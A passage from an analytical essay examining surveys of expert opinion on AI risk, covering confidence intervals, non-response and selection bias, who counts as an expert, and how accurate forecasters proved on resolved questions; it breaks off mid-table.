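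He also recommends publishing two points on the curve instead of a single date. Even two points can't describe the FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100, where many respondents gave probabilities near zero and many others gave probabilities near 100%. Any average falls between these two groups, in a range that few respondents chose.

### What a narrow confidence interval means

AI Impacts draws a 95% confidence interval around its combined curves, and the interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. Analysts calculate such an interval by bootstrapping. They draw thousands of random samples from the survey answers, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and see how much the average changes from one sample to the next. The interval shows how precisely the survey has measured the average opinion of people like its respondents, so a narrower interval does not necessarily mean that researchers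 had begun to agree.

With more respondents, the interval shrinks even if opinions stay as far apart as before. The question about extinction or severe disempowerment from AI in general is a good example:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 149 | 1,321 |
| Mean answer | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Standard deviation | 22.1 points | 23 points |
| Approximate 95% confidence interval for the mean | 12.2% to 19.2% | 15.0% to 17.4% |

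The interval was about a third as wide in 2023 as in 2022, even though individual answers varied slightly more, because there were about nine times as many respondents. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents.

A chart needs to show the range of individual answers to show disagreement. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. Researchers may not realise how far apart they are. AI Impacts asked 671 of them to compare their own expectations for the arrival of HLMI with those of a typical colleague. Only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot", and 44% chose "not much".

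A narrow interval also does not show whether the average is correct, because a larger sample does not remove an error that respondents share. With a million respondents, AI Impacts could have measured their average dates for HLMI and FAOL almost perfectly, and the two dates might still have been 69 years apart.

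## Who answers these surveys, and who does not?

Most researchers who receive a questionnaire about the future of AI ignore it. If those who reply are more worried than their colleagues, the results will overstate how worried the field is. Survey researchers call this non-response bias, and a large number of replies doesn't correct it. The sampling frame, the list from which organisers draw the people they invite, can also skew the results, because anyone who isn't on it has no chance to answer.

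### How much bias can a low response rate hide?

For an average, the bias is the product of two numbers:

bias = share who did not respond × (mean of respondents − mean of non-respondents)

In the 2023 ESPAI, 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted responded, and their mean probability for an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI was 9%. Nobody knows what the other 85% would have answered. If their mean would have been 5%, the mean for everyone contacted would be 5.6%, and the survey's figure would be too high by 3.4 percentage points (0.85 × 4). If their mean would also have been 9%, the same response rate would cause no bias.

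The bias from non-response is the share of people who didn't answer multiplied by the gap between their answers and those of the people who did. Raising the response rate reduces only the share. A survey with a 60% response rate and a 10-point gap is off by 4 points, while one with a 15% response rate and a 2-point gap is off by 1.7. In the comments below *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a pseudonymous critic pointed out that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%, and declined to conclude much from a survey with 15%. The journals' rule is a sensible precaution because a low response rate leaves room for a large bias, but a low rate doesn't show whether a result is wrong or in which direction.

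In ESPAI, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, but they make up only about 9% of everyone contacted. Without assumptions about the non-respondents, the true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 9%, if all the non-respondents would have given lower answers, to 94%, if they would all have given 5% or more. Narrowing that range requires some evidence about why people didn't respond.

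### Who received ESPAI, and who opened it?

Grace and colleagues started with everyone who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal.

| Stage | People | Share of working addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Authors on the list | About 21,800 | |
| Email address found | 20,066 | |
| Email address worked | 18,459 | 100% |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 18% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 15% |
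| Finished | 2,650 | 14% |

Nearly all the loss came from about 15,200 people with working addresses who did not open the survey. Some may never have seen the email.

Grace and colleagues consider a 15% response rate normal for a large survey of experts. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median was 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect only about 10%. This is a fair defence of the organisers' effort, but it doesn't show that the survey is unbiased, since other large surveys could be biased too.

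### How lopsided would the response have to be?

Suppose researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance were *k* times as likely to respond as everyone else. The true share of such researchers would then be:

true share = (0.58/k) / (0.58/k + 0.42)

The table also shows the response rates each value of *k* implies, given that 15% responded overall.

| *k* | Response rate among the more worried | Response rate among the rest | True share giving at least 5% |
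|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 58% |
| 1.4 | 17.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 21% | 11% | 41% |
| 3 | 28% | 9% | 32% |

The median that newspapers quote is sensitive to who responds. Once *k* passes about 1.4, fewer than half of researchers give 5% or more, so the median drops below 5%. A difference of only five percentage points in response rates would make *k* that large.

Response bias is much less likely to overturn the finding that a large minority is worried. Even if the more worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the others, nearly a third of the field would still give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The true share would be below a tenth only if the more worried researchers were more than twelve times as likely to respond, which would mean that nearly nine in ten of them responded.

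Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, told the pseudonymous critic that a *k* of three seemed "implausibly large" and that even two would surprise him. The biggest differences AI Impacts had measured between groups, such as academics and people in industry, were about a factor of 1.5, and he thought 1.5 was a reasonable guess for the effect of opinions too. On his estimate, if 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, the true share might be 30% or 50%, since the bias could run in either direction.

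Christiano concluded that the low response rate doesn't seriously undermine the survey's main result. This holds for the claim that many researchers are worried, but his factor of 1.5 would bring the median below 5%. Applied in the other direction, it would raise the share giving at least 5% from 58% to 67%.

### Was ESPAI slanted?

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers complained that the 2023 survey leaned towards alarm. AI Impacts has received some of its funding from backers of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human existence. Grace and colleagues list Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the survey's funders.

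Three of the researchers who spoke to the magazine had reacted differently to the invitation. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some required respondents to assume HLMI would be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't respond because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work.

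Dietterich's refusal is the kind that produces non-response bias, because his opinion of the subject affected his decision. Mitchell's would cause bias only if busy people had different views from people with time to spare. She suspected that junior researchers, and people keen to have their voices heard, were more likely to answer. She also pointed out that AI Impacts had left FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics, out of its sampling frame. Even a 100% response rate would not have corrected that omission.

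A perfect response rate would not have answered the objections to the questions either. On funding, AI Impacts replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that it spends much of the money on paying respondents to reduce bias. This is a good answer to the suspicion that somebody distorted the results. But even if everyone involved is honest, funders and organisers who care about extinction are more likely to pay for and write questions about it. Grace told the magazine that at least one survey should ask about extinction.

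O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticised ESPAI's focus on probabilities and instead asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% gave answers about existential risk. This doesn't contradict ESPAI, because someone can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about criminals misusing AI. But it shows how much survey organisers' interests affect which opinions the public hears about.

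### How good is AI Impacts' evidence against bias?

AI Impacts has more evidence about its non-respondents than most organisers collect. Its emails described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so a researcher who had never heard of ESPAI could hardly have accepted or refused because of the extinction questions. However, the survey was already well known, and the emails linked to earlier rounds and gave the names and affiliations of some of the organisers. Dietterich, for example, compared the questions with those of "previous years".

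In 2022, Grace sent invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. Before reminders, 8% or 9% of recipients responded to each combination of logos. AI Impacts admits that this wasn't a careful experiment. Equal response rates also wouldn't prove that the same kinds of people responded, since a logo could attract some researchers and put off as many others.

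Payment should help, because it gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. In 2023, AI Impacts offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The group offered money responded at a much higher rate, so AI Impacts then extended the offer to everyone. A larger payment may not raise the response rate further. When the critic suggested offering $100 to a smaller sample, Grace answered that she had tried that sum the year before and "if anything it lowered the response rate".

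AI Impacts counts anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent, and 95% of the 2023 respondents finished the survey. People who dislike questions about extinction therefore can't have distorted the results much by dropping out halfway. AI Impacts also argues that if such questions put many people off, more respondents would have quit on reaching them. That is less convincing, because respondents had $50 to gain by carrying on, and Van Erven, for one, took part despite disliking the questions.

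Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. If all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, including them would cut the share giving at least 5% from 58% to about 49%, just enough to pull the median below 5%. Most of them probably left for reasons other than thinking such an outcome unlikely, so the real effect should be much smaller.

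The completion figure also applies only to 2023. In 2022, only 73% of respondents finished the survey, and 559 of 738 answered the question about HLMI's long-run impact. These missing answers weaken the evidence that respondents grew more optimistic between the rounds. The share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, but if everyone who left the question unanswered in 2022 would have given less than 10%, the 2022 share would have been only 36%. That assumption is extreme, but a milder version of it could account for part of the fall.

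AI Impacts' best evidence is the 5% median on the extinction questions among respondents who had hardly thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Campaigners against AI risk are unlikely to be in that group, so they can't be the reason for its median. Also, only 10.3% of all respondents said they had thought about the subject "a great deal". Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, 53% of the remaining respondents did too.

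This evidence addresses the concern that enthusiasts are over-represented, but it doesn't rule out that sceptics are under-represented. A researcher who thinks talk of extinction is silly may have spent no time on it, and may also delete emails about the future of AI. Such researchers could be missing even from the group of respondents who had thought little about the subject.

In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could say why they had declined. Twelve people used it, and two of them mentioned consequences they wanted to prevent, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from other problems. AI Impacts doubts that as many as 10% of non-respondents refuse because of their opinions, and says that the effect would be small even if they did. The arithmetic supports this. If 10% of the 2023 non-respondents had refused for such reasons and would all have answered below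 5%, and the rest resembled the respondents, the share giving at least 5% would be 53%. If the figure were 17%, or two in twelve, the share would be just under 50%, which would put the median below 5%. Twelve volunteers are not enough to establish which figure is closer to the truth.

### Did the respondents look like the field?

Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and researchers in Asia were 84% as likely.

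Correcting these imbalances would change the headline results very little. Respondents in industry and academia both gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions. Women, who made up only about a tenth of the sample, expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. If a representative sample were 14% women, and women were 20 percentage points less likely than men to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, the share of all respondents giving it that chance would fall by about one point. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America, so a higher response from Asia would probably have made the results more pessimistic.

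Mitchell was right that senior researchers responded less often, but those who did respond mostly held similar views to the whole sample. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% overall. Among respondents with 20 years or more in their field, 48% did, so their median was slightly below 5%.

Checks like these can detect bias only when it is related to characteristics that outsiders can look up, such as a researcher's sex, employer or citations. Researchers' opinions about extinction usually aren't public. If worried researchers in each of these groups were somewhat more likely to respond than their unworried colleagues, the sample could match the field on every measured characteristic and still be more worried than the field as a whole.

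A better test would be to try much harder to reach a random sample of non-respondents. AI Impacts itself suggests paying some people far more than $50 and measuring the effect. If those who needed persuading gave the same answers as those who replied at once, a large bias would be unlikely. If they were less worried, the organisers could estimate the difference and adjust the overall results. Given Grace's experience with $100, a phone call or a request from a colleague might work better than more money.

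### How did other surveys find their respondents?

The surveys that began with a list of published authors have response rates we can compare:

| Survey | People invited | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 authors at two machine-learning conferences | 524 | 20% |
| ESPAI, 2022 | Half the authors at two machine-learning conferences | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Authors at five conferences and one journal | 2,778 | 15% |
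| Field, 2025 | 1,090 people, mostly authors at one conference | 111 | 10% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | Target group of 6,323 computational linguistics authors | 327 | 5% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 99,516 authors of AI preprints | 4,260 | 4% |

Survey organisers calculate response rates differently. AI Impacts compares a 15% response rate for its own survey, ESPAI, with 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues, who report 7.6%. The 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, while the 4% counts only the responses they kept for analysis. Dividing completed questionnaires by emails sent gives 13% for ESPAI and 5% for O'Donovan and colleagues. ESPAI's rate is still higher, but the gap is smaller than in AI Impacts' comparison.

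O'Donovan and colleagues drew a random sample from 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of a large preprint archive between January 2020 and February 2024. This group is much broader than ESPAI's, because it includes scientists who use AI as a tool, social scientists who study it, and people whose papers never reached a leading conference. It is better than ESPAI's for studying everyone who works with AI, but worse for studying the researchers at the front of the field. The organisers offered no payment, and they assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to respond. Fewer than one in twenty of those invited were in the final analysis, and the survey's large size does not protect against that bias.

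Field invited the NeurIPS authors, the Cambridge safety fellows, about 100 doctoral students and about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the fellowship. Since safety researchers answered very differently from everyone else, his overall percentages depend partly on how many fellows he happened to invite. His comparisons between the groups don't have this problem, though they are based on few respondents.

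For some surveys, a response rate would mean little because there is no list of everyone in the field. Caviola and Saad found their 67 participants through research groups on digital minds, academic networks, AI organisations and professional contacts, and by approaching people who had written about consciousness and AI welfare. Of the 50 participants who gave a location, 42 were in the United States or Britain. Even if everyone they approached had taken part, the result would still depend on whom Caviola and Saad knew and whose work they had read. They say they wanted informed reasoning from people who had thought about the subject and weren't trying to represent all expert opinion. They refer readers who want a more representative sample to the survey of AI researchers by Dreksler and colleagues. The survey's estimate of a 50% chance of a digital mind by 2050 is therefore the view of a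 group interested in the subject.

Francken and colleagues recruited respondents at conferences on consciousness science. People who attend these conferences probably think that science can make progress on consciousness. Philosophers who doubt this, and neuroscientists who avoid the subject, were less likely to take part. That matters for the question about machines because respondents who thought science could fully explain consciousness were also more likely to say that machines could have it.

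The XPT's length created another kind of selection, because not everyone kept working on its dozens of questions. One participant recalled that only about a third of their group joined the discussions. Those who persist are likely to be unusually interested in the subject or the prize money.

The experts and superforecasters in the tournament also came from different social circles. Across all fields, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the eightfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters in their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI could therefore reflect where the organisers recruited, rather than technical knowledge. The attendance figures alone can't settle this, because some experts may have gone to a meetup only after their own work had made them worried.

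## Does expertise shape the opinion, or does the opinion shape who becomes an expert?

Even if every specialist in a field answered a survey, the result would depend on who had chosen to become a specialist. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 researchers are worried about AI, and 10% of the worried researchers go into AI safety, along with 1% of the others. The field then has 100 worried members and 90 unworried ones, so 53% of safety specialists are worried, compared with 10% of all researchers, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

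Selection into a field occurs when people who already hold a view become specialists in the subject it concerns. Learning could produce the same survey percentages if people chose the field for other reasons and their studies then convinced them. A survey that asks only what specialists believe now can't show whether selection or learning produced the result.

### Why are so many philosophers of religion theists?

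The best-known example is the 2009 PhilPapers survey, in which 72.3% of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 11.6% of other philosophers. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, lists two later surveys with similar gaps, of 73.1% against 23.9% and 60.5% against 15%. For selection alone to explain these figures, theists would have to be between 9 and 20 times as likely as other philosophers to specialise in the philosophy of religion. That may be plausible, since De Cruz points out that people who like sport are also more likely to find the philosophy of sport relevant.

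Some philosophers see the gap as a reason to take theism more seriously. The blog What's Wrong with the World (2009) argued that specialists understand the arguments best, so other philosophers must be too confident in their atheism. According to exapologist (2012), in *Interesting Discussion of the Results of Helen de Cruz's Recent Survey*, the main reply was that believers had self-selected into the field and then judged the arguments with a bias towards their existing beliefs. In a passage quoted in First Things' *arguments for believers* (2012), De Cruz wrote that she had first attributed her results mainly to this bias, but that a closer analysis of individual arguments had persuaded her that specialising made a difference too.

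For the 2018 study, De Cruz asked specialists what had drawn them to the subject and whether their beliefs had changed. She recruited them through a mailing list and philosophy blogs, and analysed 139 sets of written answers. Of the respondents, 43.9% gave religious upbringing or identity as a reason, 33.1% gave philosophical interest, and only 7.2% mentioned a wish to defend or spread their views. Seventeen people had gone from belief to non-belief, often as undergraduates, and thirteen had gone the other way, so believers were slightly more common before these changes than after.

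De Cruz also found that 12 of the 33 current atheists and agnostics were former believers, while only 11 of the 85 current theists were former non-believers. But to find out what studying the subject does to people, we need to group them by where they started:

| | Theist now | Atheist or agnostic now | Changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started as a believer (86) | 74 | 12 | 14% |
| Started as a non-believer (32) | 11 | 21 | 34% |

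(This assumes that anyone De Cruz did not count as having switched started with their present view, which simplifies some complicated histories.)

Non-believers were more than twice as likely as believers to change sides, but this may not reflect learning, because non-believers who found the arguments weak had little reason to specialise and would be missing from the table. The overall balance is more informative. There were 86 believers at the start and 85 theists at the end, so studying the subject doesn't seem to have created the majority.

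Even this doesn't settle the matter, because De Cruz surveyed only specialists. If most other philosophers also grew up religious, we would still need to explain why they lost their faith and the specialists kept it.

Selection doesn't show that the specialists are wrong, since their arguments may still be good. De Cruz argues that realising their upbringing led them to the subject gives Christian philosophers no reason to distrust their conclusions. But someone who can't assess the arguments and counts specialists instead learns very little if the count mostly reflects who entered the field.

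### Do people who know more about AI risk worry more?

In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question gave a median of 9% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little or very little. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that such a difference could arise because thinking about the question raises people's estimates, or because people with higher estimates are more likely to think about it.

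The same paper also includes a comparison with a much larger difference, which is probably a mistake. In that comparison, 71% of respondents who had thought more put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, against 34% of those who had thought less. But another table gives a median of 5% for the first group, which would be impossible if 71% of them had answered above 10%.

Field measured knowledge more directly. He asked his 111 participants how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". Everyone knew something about machine learning algorithms, but 63% had at best heard of the safety concept of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. For scalable oversight, another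 safety concept, which covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, the figure was 58%.

The table shows the correlation between familiarity with each concept and agreement with three statements. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 would mean a perfect negative relationship, in which agreement falls as familiarity rises.

| Familiarity with | Catastrophic risks are overstated | We can always just turn AIs off | Researchers should be concerned |
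|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Scalable oversight | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.06 |
| Instrumental convergence | −0.23 | −0.30 | 0.09 |

The correlations only weakly support Field's suggestion that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Even the strongest, −0.30, accounts for only 9% of the variation in answers, and none of the correlations in the last column is statistically significant.

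The safety researchers in the sample may also explain much of the pattern, because they knew the vocabulary and were by far the most worried group. The averages Field published suggest a correlation of about −0.4 between being a safety researcher and agreeing that the risks are overstated. A handful of people who joined the field because they were worried, and learned its terms afterwards, could account for much of the −0.23 correlation. The correlation among academics alone would be a better test.

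Field also ran an experiment that randomly assigned each participant one of four passages to read. Three warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading. Their views moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and very different passages had similar effects. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments, but reading for less than five minutes may affect people's views much less than years of study.

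### How could we separate learning from selection?

The most useful data would be views recorded before training. Researchers could ask several thousand new doctoral students for their estimates, then ask the same people again five years later. If selection is the main cause, the future safety specialists should already be more worried than the other students in the first survey. If learning is the main cause, they should start out much like everyone else and become more worried as they study. Fellowships could run a smaller version by surveying all their applicants and comparing those they accepted with those they narrowly turned down, who were presumably just as interested.

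A study of how experts form their views has to start surveying them early in their careers. PhilPapers surveyed some of the same philosophers in 2009 and 2020, and on most questions the group's overall support for a position changed by less than two percentage points. If AI researchers are similar, following established professors for a decade would reveal little about how they formed their views.

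*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a much shorter before-and-after study. In March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a moderated conversation. Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 89 answered both before and after the event.

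Before Soares spoke, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the 5% in ESPAI. The questions differed slightly, because the Harvard version told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". But self-selection is an obvious explanation for much of the gap, since these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Even if all 180 had answered, they would not have been typical of people outside the audience. Within the audience, people who knew more about the subject did not start with higher estimates than people who knew less.

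After the event, the median had risen to the 60–80% range. The change depended on how familiar people said they had been with the arguments:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

So people do change their minds when they hear arguments, particularly arguments that are new to them. But we can't tell whether they learned something true. An equally good speaker on the other side might have lowered the same newcomers' estimates, and there was no second audience to test this. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study, and 40 attendees answered only the first survey. The sample of experts was also small, since the 20% who lowered their estimates were two people.

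A long-term study of doctoral students would face the same difficulty. If students became more worried during a safety programme, we would know the programme had changed their opinions, but not whether the new opinions were more accurate. It would help to compare them with students who had spent as long with sceptical supervisors.

### Do people who build AI have reasons to think it safe?

Selection can also make a field less worried. Someone who thinks AI research could kill everyone has a strong reason to avoid the field or leave it. Those who stay have salaries, reputations and friendships that depend on the work being worthwhile. Soares and Kestin mention career choice as something that could bias AI researchers' estimates downwards.

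Comparing industry with academia is one way to look for this bias, since company researchers usually have more money at stake. In ESPAI, the two groups had the same medians on the extinction questions. Among Field's participants, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 36% of them wanted to build artificial general intelligence as fast as possible, compared with 23% of academics. But they were less inclined than academics to say that safety work slows progress and wastes time. Fewer than twenty of Field's participants worked in industry, so all these differences could be due to chance.

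The comparison would also miss any bias that the two groups share. Academics who study machine learning chose the same subject, and their careers depend on it too. A better comparison group would be people who left AI, or who considered a career in it and decided against it.

Safety researchers have interests of their own, because their funding and status depend on other people taking the danger seriously. The philosophy of religion has a similar problem: 30% of De Cruz's respondents worked at faith-based institutions. We can't correct for these biases by ignoring everyone who has a stake in the answer, because hardly any specialists would be left. We also can't assume that the biases of AI developers and safety researchers cancel out, because nobody has measured either.

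### Who is an expert on extinction or machine consciousness?

Survey organisers have to decide who counts as an expert, which isn't obvious for human extinction. Field notes that being skilled at developing AI doesn't necessarily make someone an expert in its safety, and the safety researchers in his sample knew slightly less about machine learning than the others did.

One way to see the difficulty is to split the risk into steps:

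P(extinction) = P(AI becomes powerful enough) × P(it acts against people, if so) × P(people fail to stop it, if so)

Suppose the first probability is between 70% and 90%, and each of the other two is between 1% and 50%. The overall risk is then between 0.007% and 22.5%. If an AI engineer establishes that the first probability is exactly 80%, the range barely narrows, to between 0.008% and 20%. The third step involves biology, military defence and politics, and few machine-learning researchers have studied any of them.

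In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down arguments made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk, and find where opposing speakers disagreed. They rarely disagreed about present facts. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, agreed on the current state of AI, but not on how fast it would improve or whether society could recover from failures. Podcast guests are not a random sample, and the reasons they give on air may not be why they hold their views. Still, if the pattern holds more widely, the dispute is mostly about questions that AI researchers' technical knowledge doesn't settle.

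The XPT shows how much the choice of expert can matter. Its organisers recruited several kinds, and Grace and colleagues give each group's median for extinction caused by AI by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1% to 4.03% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |

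The three expert groups' intervals overlap, so we can't be confident that their views differed. But an organiser who chose the existential-risk experts would report a figure twelve times as high as one who chose the superforecasters. The existential-risk experts may know more about the subject than anyone else, or they may have chosen it because they already thought the danger was serious. Superforecasters earned that title by forecasting other questions accurately, regardless of their views on AI.

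Different groups know about different parts of the machine consciousness question. AI engineers know how a system works, neuroscientists know which processes accompany experience in human brains, and philosophers study whether the same processes would produce experience in a machine. Forecasters may be best at predicting when someone will build a conscious machine, but only after someone else has said what would count as one. It makes more sense to ask each group about its own part than to average everyone's final answer. That still leaves open whether software can have experiences at all, and specialists may have chosen their field partly because of their answer to that question. This might be one reason the digital minds researchers in Caviola and Saad's survey gave much higher probabilities than the forecasters.

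De Cruz says selection also narrows the range of views that experts study, which she considers more serious than a lopsided vote. Because most philosophers of religion come from Christian or secular Western backgrounds, they have mainly examined Christianity, a generic theism and scientific naturalism, and have left many other religious views almost unexplored. The same could happen in consciousness research if people who find the standard theories unpromising tend to work on something else. A theory that would have changed everyone's estimate might then never appear on the questionnaire.

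## How accurate were experts on the questions that have since been settled?

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, but the people who make such forecasts often forecast nearer events too. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the 2022 forecasts with what happened.

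### AI was faster than forecast and climate technology slower

Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on well-known tests. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the result AI achieved.

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (July 2025) | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
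| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

An event with an 8.6% chance happens about one time in twelve, so a single surprise wouldn't prove much. Here, all four forecasts were wrong in the same direction. But the errors probably all happened because language models improved faster than people expected in 2022, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated mistakes would be.

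Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology and overestimated its progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

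In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They may simply have been optimistic about the technology they work on, though two fields are too few to be sure.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, with an average score 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, or roughly the 3rd percentile.

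Individual participants were still less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which such rules predict well. The rules are no use for judging the risk of extinction, because a rule that predicts no change would always put it at zero.

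### What averaging can fix

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation.

Averaging works because some people guess too high and others too low. Suppose everyone's forecast contains a shared error *b*, plus an individual error that has a typical size of *s* and is independent of other people's. The expected squared error of the average of *n* forecasts is:

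b² + s²/n

If the shared error is 10 percentage points and the individual errors are typically 20, one person's forecast will typically be off by 22 points. The average of 30 people's forecasts will be off by about 11, and the average of a million by 10. The median behaves similarly.

Both groups underestimated how well AI would do on the tests, so they shared much of their error. The size of the shared error in their extinction estimates is unknown, and measuring it would require resolved questions of the same kind.

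### Accurate forecasters did not agree about long-range risk

The XPT's organisers also checked whether participants who were more accurate on short-range questions answered the long-range ones differently. They sorted participants into quarters by accuracy and compared each quarter's estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

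The accurate forecasters did not cluster around one estimate of the risk from AI. If they had, we would have more reason to trust that estimate. The forecasters' scores on these 38 questions therefore give no extra support to either the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI or the AI experts' estimate of 3%.

The correlation is between short-range accuracy and long-range beliefs, and nobody knows which of those beliefs are accurate, so it doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless over long periods. Skilled forecasters might be better than others at judging extinction risk on average and still disagree widely among themselves.

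A real link could also be hard to see in data this noisy. Luck has a large effect on anyone's score over 38 questions, and it weakens the observed correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that is due to skill)

If skill accounted for 30% of the variation, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.22. With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. The XPT could therefore have missed a modest link, though probably not a strong one. Many of the questions also had nothing to do with AI, and someone good at forecasting the price of hydrogen may have no special insight into AI.

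A survey only about AI had a similar result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyse forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had heard about the survey through a newsletter or social media. Those who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by then, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Three-quarters of the forecasters thought HLMI had more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, so they were much more worried as a group than ESPAI's respondents.

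More of the XPT's questions will have answers in 2030, when the organisers can test accuracy over about eight years instead of three. On one of these questions, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%.

### ESPAI's predictions for particular tasks

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues noted in the first ESPAI report, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), that many of the survey's milestones were due within a decade and would provide "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts". That decade ended in mid-2026. The 2016 respondents had expected 20 of the 32 tasks to be feasible by then.

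The table gives the dates by which the combined forecast reached 50% for some of the tasks. In 2023, researchers expected all but six of 39 tasks by 2033.

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2023 forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | By 2033 | Roughly on time: the program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
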